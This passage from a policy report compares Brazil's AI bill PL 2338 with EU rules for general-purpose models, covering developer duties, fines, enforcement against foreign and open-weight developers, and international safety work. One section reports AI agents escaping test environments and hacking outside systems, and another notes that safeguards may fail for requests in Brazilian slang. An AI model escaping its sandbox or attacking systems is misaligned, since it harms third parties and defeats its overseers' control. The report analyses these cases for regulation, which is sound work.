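| Trigger for the heavier duties | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Significant impact on fundamental rights |
| Who decides | Developer notifies, Commission can designate | Developer assesses, ANPD can probably reclassify |
| Testing | Developer must evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | Developer must document its tests |
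| Reducing risks | Required | No express duty since article 31 was cut |
| Protecting the model from theft | Required | No specific duty |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | R$50 million or 2% of revenue in Brazil |

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the EU duties. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Companies that sign this chapter promise to set out in advance how much risk they will accept, and to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

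The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. PL 2338 also lets developers show that they comply by using codes of practice, which ANPD can approve. ANPD could therefore accept the European code, which would make the vague duties in article 30 more specific with little extra work.

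### Chile, Colombia and Mexico

Chile's 2024 bill has no chapter on general-purpose models, so their developers would mainly have duties tied to particular uses, such as making sure a chatbot tells people it is a machine. The government's replacement bill of 4 December 2026 is even less likely to cover these models separately, because Lincolao planned it without risk categories. Colombia's lapsed bill, PL 043, had four classes, none of them for models. Its territorial reach was wide enough to cover a developer in California, but that developer would mostly have had to label content.

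Monreal's 2024 bill in Mexico likewise had three risk classes and none for general-purpose models. Peru's regulation also classifies only uses. In all four countries, no special duties would apply to a model that was very good at finding security holes until somebody used it for a listed purpose.

### An American model arrives in Brazil

Suppose Brazil publishes the law on 1 March 2027, and on 1 October a San Francisco company releases a new frontier model in Brazil. Consumers use it through an app, and other companies pay to connect their software to it through an interface called an API.

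| When | What the developer owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 October 2027 | Preliminary assessment | Kept on file unless ANPD asks for it |
| Before 1 October 2027, if there is systemic risk | Records of the model, its tests and its remaining risks | Kept on file |
| Before 1 October 2027, if there is systemic risk | Summary of the training data | The public |
| Before 1 October 2027, if there is systemic risk | Technical documentation and instructions | Companies that build on the model |
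| From 1 October 2027 | Help with reducing risks | Companies that use the API |
| From the end of February 2029 | Reports of serious incidents | ANPD and sector regulators |

The rules for general-purpose AI would take effect in late August 2027, so the company would have to comply before its October release. If it had released the model in July, it could argue that it had no duties under article 30 until its next version, because those duties apply before a release.

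If the software firm in Recife builds its CV filter on the API, the filter is high-risk and the firm needs an impact assessment. The firm has to know, for example, whether the model treats women's names differently from men's. The San Francisco company must cooperate for as long as it provides the service, but it can withhold trade secrets, so the Recife firm might have to test the model for bias itself.

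The company must also take measures against prohibited uses of its model. CGI.br wants a new ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Like most of the existing bans, it would apply only to tools built for that purpose, so it would cover a nudification app but probably not a general chatbot.

If the company decided that its model had no systemic risk and refused to show ANPD the assessment, ANPD could not impose penalties under the AI law until the end of February 2029. Until then, it could ask a court for an order or, if the dispute involved personal data, use the LGPD, as it did against Meta. After that, ANPD could open a case, impose daily fines while the case continued, and finally fine the company or suspend its system in Brazil.

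Brazil's R$50 million fine would be small for a frontier developer. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of €600 million, about 75 times as much. Suspension is the more serious threat, because it would cut the company off from its Brazilian customers.

ANPD would need help to enforce a suspension against a company with no office in Brazil. The November draft has no article on companies abroad, whereas the LGPD expressly covers anyone who offers services to people in Brazil. The draft also lacks the EU's requirement that foreign developers appoint a local representative. Brazil's Supreme Court faced this problem in August 2024, when X had closed its Brazilian office and would not name a representative. The court ordered internet providers to block the network and lifted the block 39 days later, after X had paid R$28.6 million in fines and named a representative.

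Judges could also order a chat app blocked. An API is harder to block, because Brazilian companies might reach the model through a cloud service that also runs their email and accounts.

### The same model as a free download

If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with powerful enough computers can download and run the model.

The duties before release would be almost the same for a model released for free. The bill counts a free release as placing a system on the market, and article 30 applies whatever the licence. Article 73 of the November draft excludes general-purpose and generative AI from the simplified rules for open standards and formats. Article 1 excludes only high-risk systems, so a developer might claim the simplified rules under that article. A university could also argue that it had no duties under article 30 because its release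 was not commercial.

After release, the bill has much less effect:

- The duty to help other companies lasts only while the developer provides a service, and a download involves no continuing service.
- A company that substantially modifies the model takes on the developer's duties, but an individual who removes the safety training at home for private purposes has none.
- ANPD could order a website to remove the weights, but not recall the copies people had already made.
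- A developer with no revenue or property in Brazil would have little reason to pay a fine.

ANPD's best remaining targets would be the Brazilian companies that host the model or build products on it. They would be easy to find and fine, but they could not remove a dangerous ability that the original developer had trained into the model. Checks before release therefore matter most for downloadable models, and the bill is weakest there.

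### What the bill does not require

Four possible safeguards are missing from the November draft:

- **Government testing before release.** No regulator has to test or approve a frontier model. ANPD can audit only high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects, so a general-purpose model might fall outside this power. The EU doesn't require approval either, but the Commission can test models afterwards.
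- **Security of the weights.** Article 17 requires companies to keep their systems secure, in terms that regulators would define later. Nothing specifically requires a developer to protect the weights from theft.
- **Limits tied to dangerous capabilities.** The bill does not set a level of ability in biology or hacking at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. The EU Act has no such level either, but the code of practice makes its signatories define their own.
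- **Duties during internal development.** The exemption in article 1 covers this stage, except for testing in real conditions. Data protection and copyright law still apply.

Gomes's reasons for the last exemption are hard to reconcile. In his November report, he rejected two amendments that would have excluded the design and development of AI, because he thought the law should cover every stage. But he also described the exemption for development and testing as broad and general.

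Regulators could add some of these safeguards without Congress. They could classify more uses as high-risk, and one criterion is a high potential for systemic harm, such as to cybersecurity. If ANPD and the other regulators listed AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks as high-risk, the agents' developers would need an impact assessment before release and ANPD could audit them. Under the final draft, the SIA would also give periodic, non-binding opinions on whether Congress should update the law. Senator Marcos Rogério had proposed that Congress review it within three years.

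### Two cases from 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

PL 2338 would give Brazil no say in such a decision. If a hospital in São Paulo relied on software built on one of those models, and the withdrawal stopped the software and put patients' lives at risk, the hospital would probably have to report a serious incident. ANPD could then order the hospital to find a substitute, but could not make Anthropic restore the model. The developer's duty to cooperate with companies that use its API covers risks and rights, but does not guarantee continued service.

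The other case is closer to what the incident rules are for. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month. Whether Brazil's rules would cover such an escape depends on four points:

- **Was the agent still in testing?** If so, the development exemption might apply. The company could say that it had never meant to test in real conditions, and a regulator could answer that conditions became real once the agent attacked a stranger's computer.
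- **Was the incident serious?** Article 42 covers serious security incidents, including risks to life, stoppages of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property and serious violations of rights. An attack that copied a company's private files could qualify, but a harmless intrusion might not.
- **Was there a link to Brazil?** An attack on a server in Campinas would provide one. If the agent attacked only computers in the United States, ANPD would have a weak claim even if the company sold the same model in Brazil.
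- **Had regulators written the rules?** The duty to report starts only after they set a deadline and define a serious incident.

A test agent that attacked a Brazilian company would therefore probably be covered, but the developer would have a reasonable argument against reporting it. The same dispute exists in Europe, where some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission is still better placed, because its code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Brazil could remove the doubt with one sentence extending the incident-reporting duty to any test that affects people or systems outside the developer's control.

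### Can Brazil supervise foreign developers?

People who want Brazil to write its own rules for frontier models can argue that its market gives it leverage, since the cases of Meta and X suggest that large foreign companies will change their conduct to keep Brazilian users. Brazil also has interests that European regulators are unlikely to protect, such as how well a model's safeguards work in Portuguese. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but comply when the same request is made in Brazilian slang.

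But in those cases the authorities wanted things they could check from outside, such as an opt-out form, a blocked account or a named representative. Checking whether a model could help someone design a virus is much harder, because it takes specialists in biology and AI, and usually a version of the model without its filters. ANPD has no record of testing models, and its new specialist posts are all for data protection.

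Regulators need little computing power of their own to test a model through an API, because the model runs on the developer's computers. Brazil would need powerful machines mainly to test downloadable models, and the government's 2024 AI plan includes a large supercomputer.

Access to data is the bigger problem. The November draft lets ANPD accredit institutions to receive data for audits and research, so university laboratories could do some of the work. But CADE, the competition regulator, is the only authority the draft expressly allows to order access to training and test data. It could do so only for high-risk systems, and only while investigating a suspected breach of competition law.

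The alternative is to rely on the EU. If the Commission made a developer retrain a model to remove a dangerous ability, Brazilians would probably benefit, because companies rarely train a separate model for each market. But a company can switch on an app's filter in Lisbon and leave it off in Recife. Relying on the EU also means accepting its priorities and pace, and the Commission began enforcing its rules only four months ago.

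Brazil could combine the two approaches by using its market to obtain information and leaving most of the testing to others. The bill could require developers to give ANPD the safety reports they already send to the AI Office. This would add little work for developers, and ANPD would need only enough experts to read the reports and ask questions. To get the Commission's own findings, Brazil would need a confidentiality agreement, because the EU Act lets the Commission share confidential information only with foreign regulators that have one. The adequacy decision of January 2026 covers personal data, so it would not be enough.

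### Brazil in international safety work

Brazil and Chile were among the 28 countries that, with the EU, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Brazil, Chile and Mexico also named experts to the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. Brazil chose André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo.

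Brazil has taken less part in the practical work. It did not join the May 2024 ministerial statement in Seoul, in which governments including Chile and Mexico agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. The international network of AI safety institutes, whose members develop and compare methods for testing models, began that November with ten members, none from Latin America. Brazil had no such institute. Under the bill, ANPD would represent Brazil in international AI bodies, in coordination with the executive. ANPD and the SIA's committee of scientists could take on some of an institute's work if the government funded it.

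Brazil has put more effort into forums where developing countries have a larger voice. In July 2025 it hosted the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, where leaders issued a statement on global AI governance. They wanted the United Nations to lead, defended each country's right to make its own rules, and asked for wider access to the technology. They also called for fair payment and protection against the unauthorised use of data, which is close to what Brazil's artists want from PL 2338.

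The statement is not binding and did not set up joint testing of models. For Brazil, its main value may be the link with China, whose companies publish many of the most capable downloadable models. ANPD would struggle to fine those developers, so it could learn more about their models through an agreement with Chinese regulators than through its own penalties.
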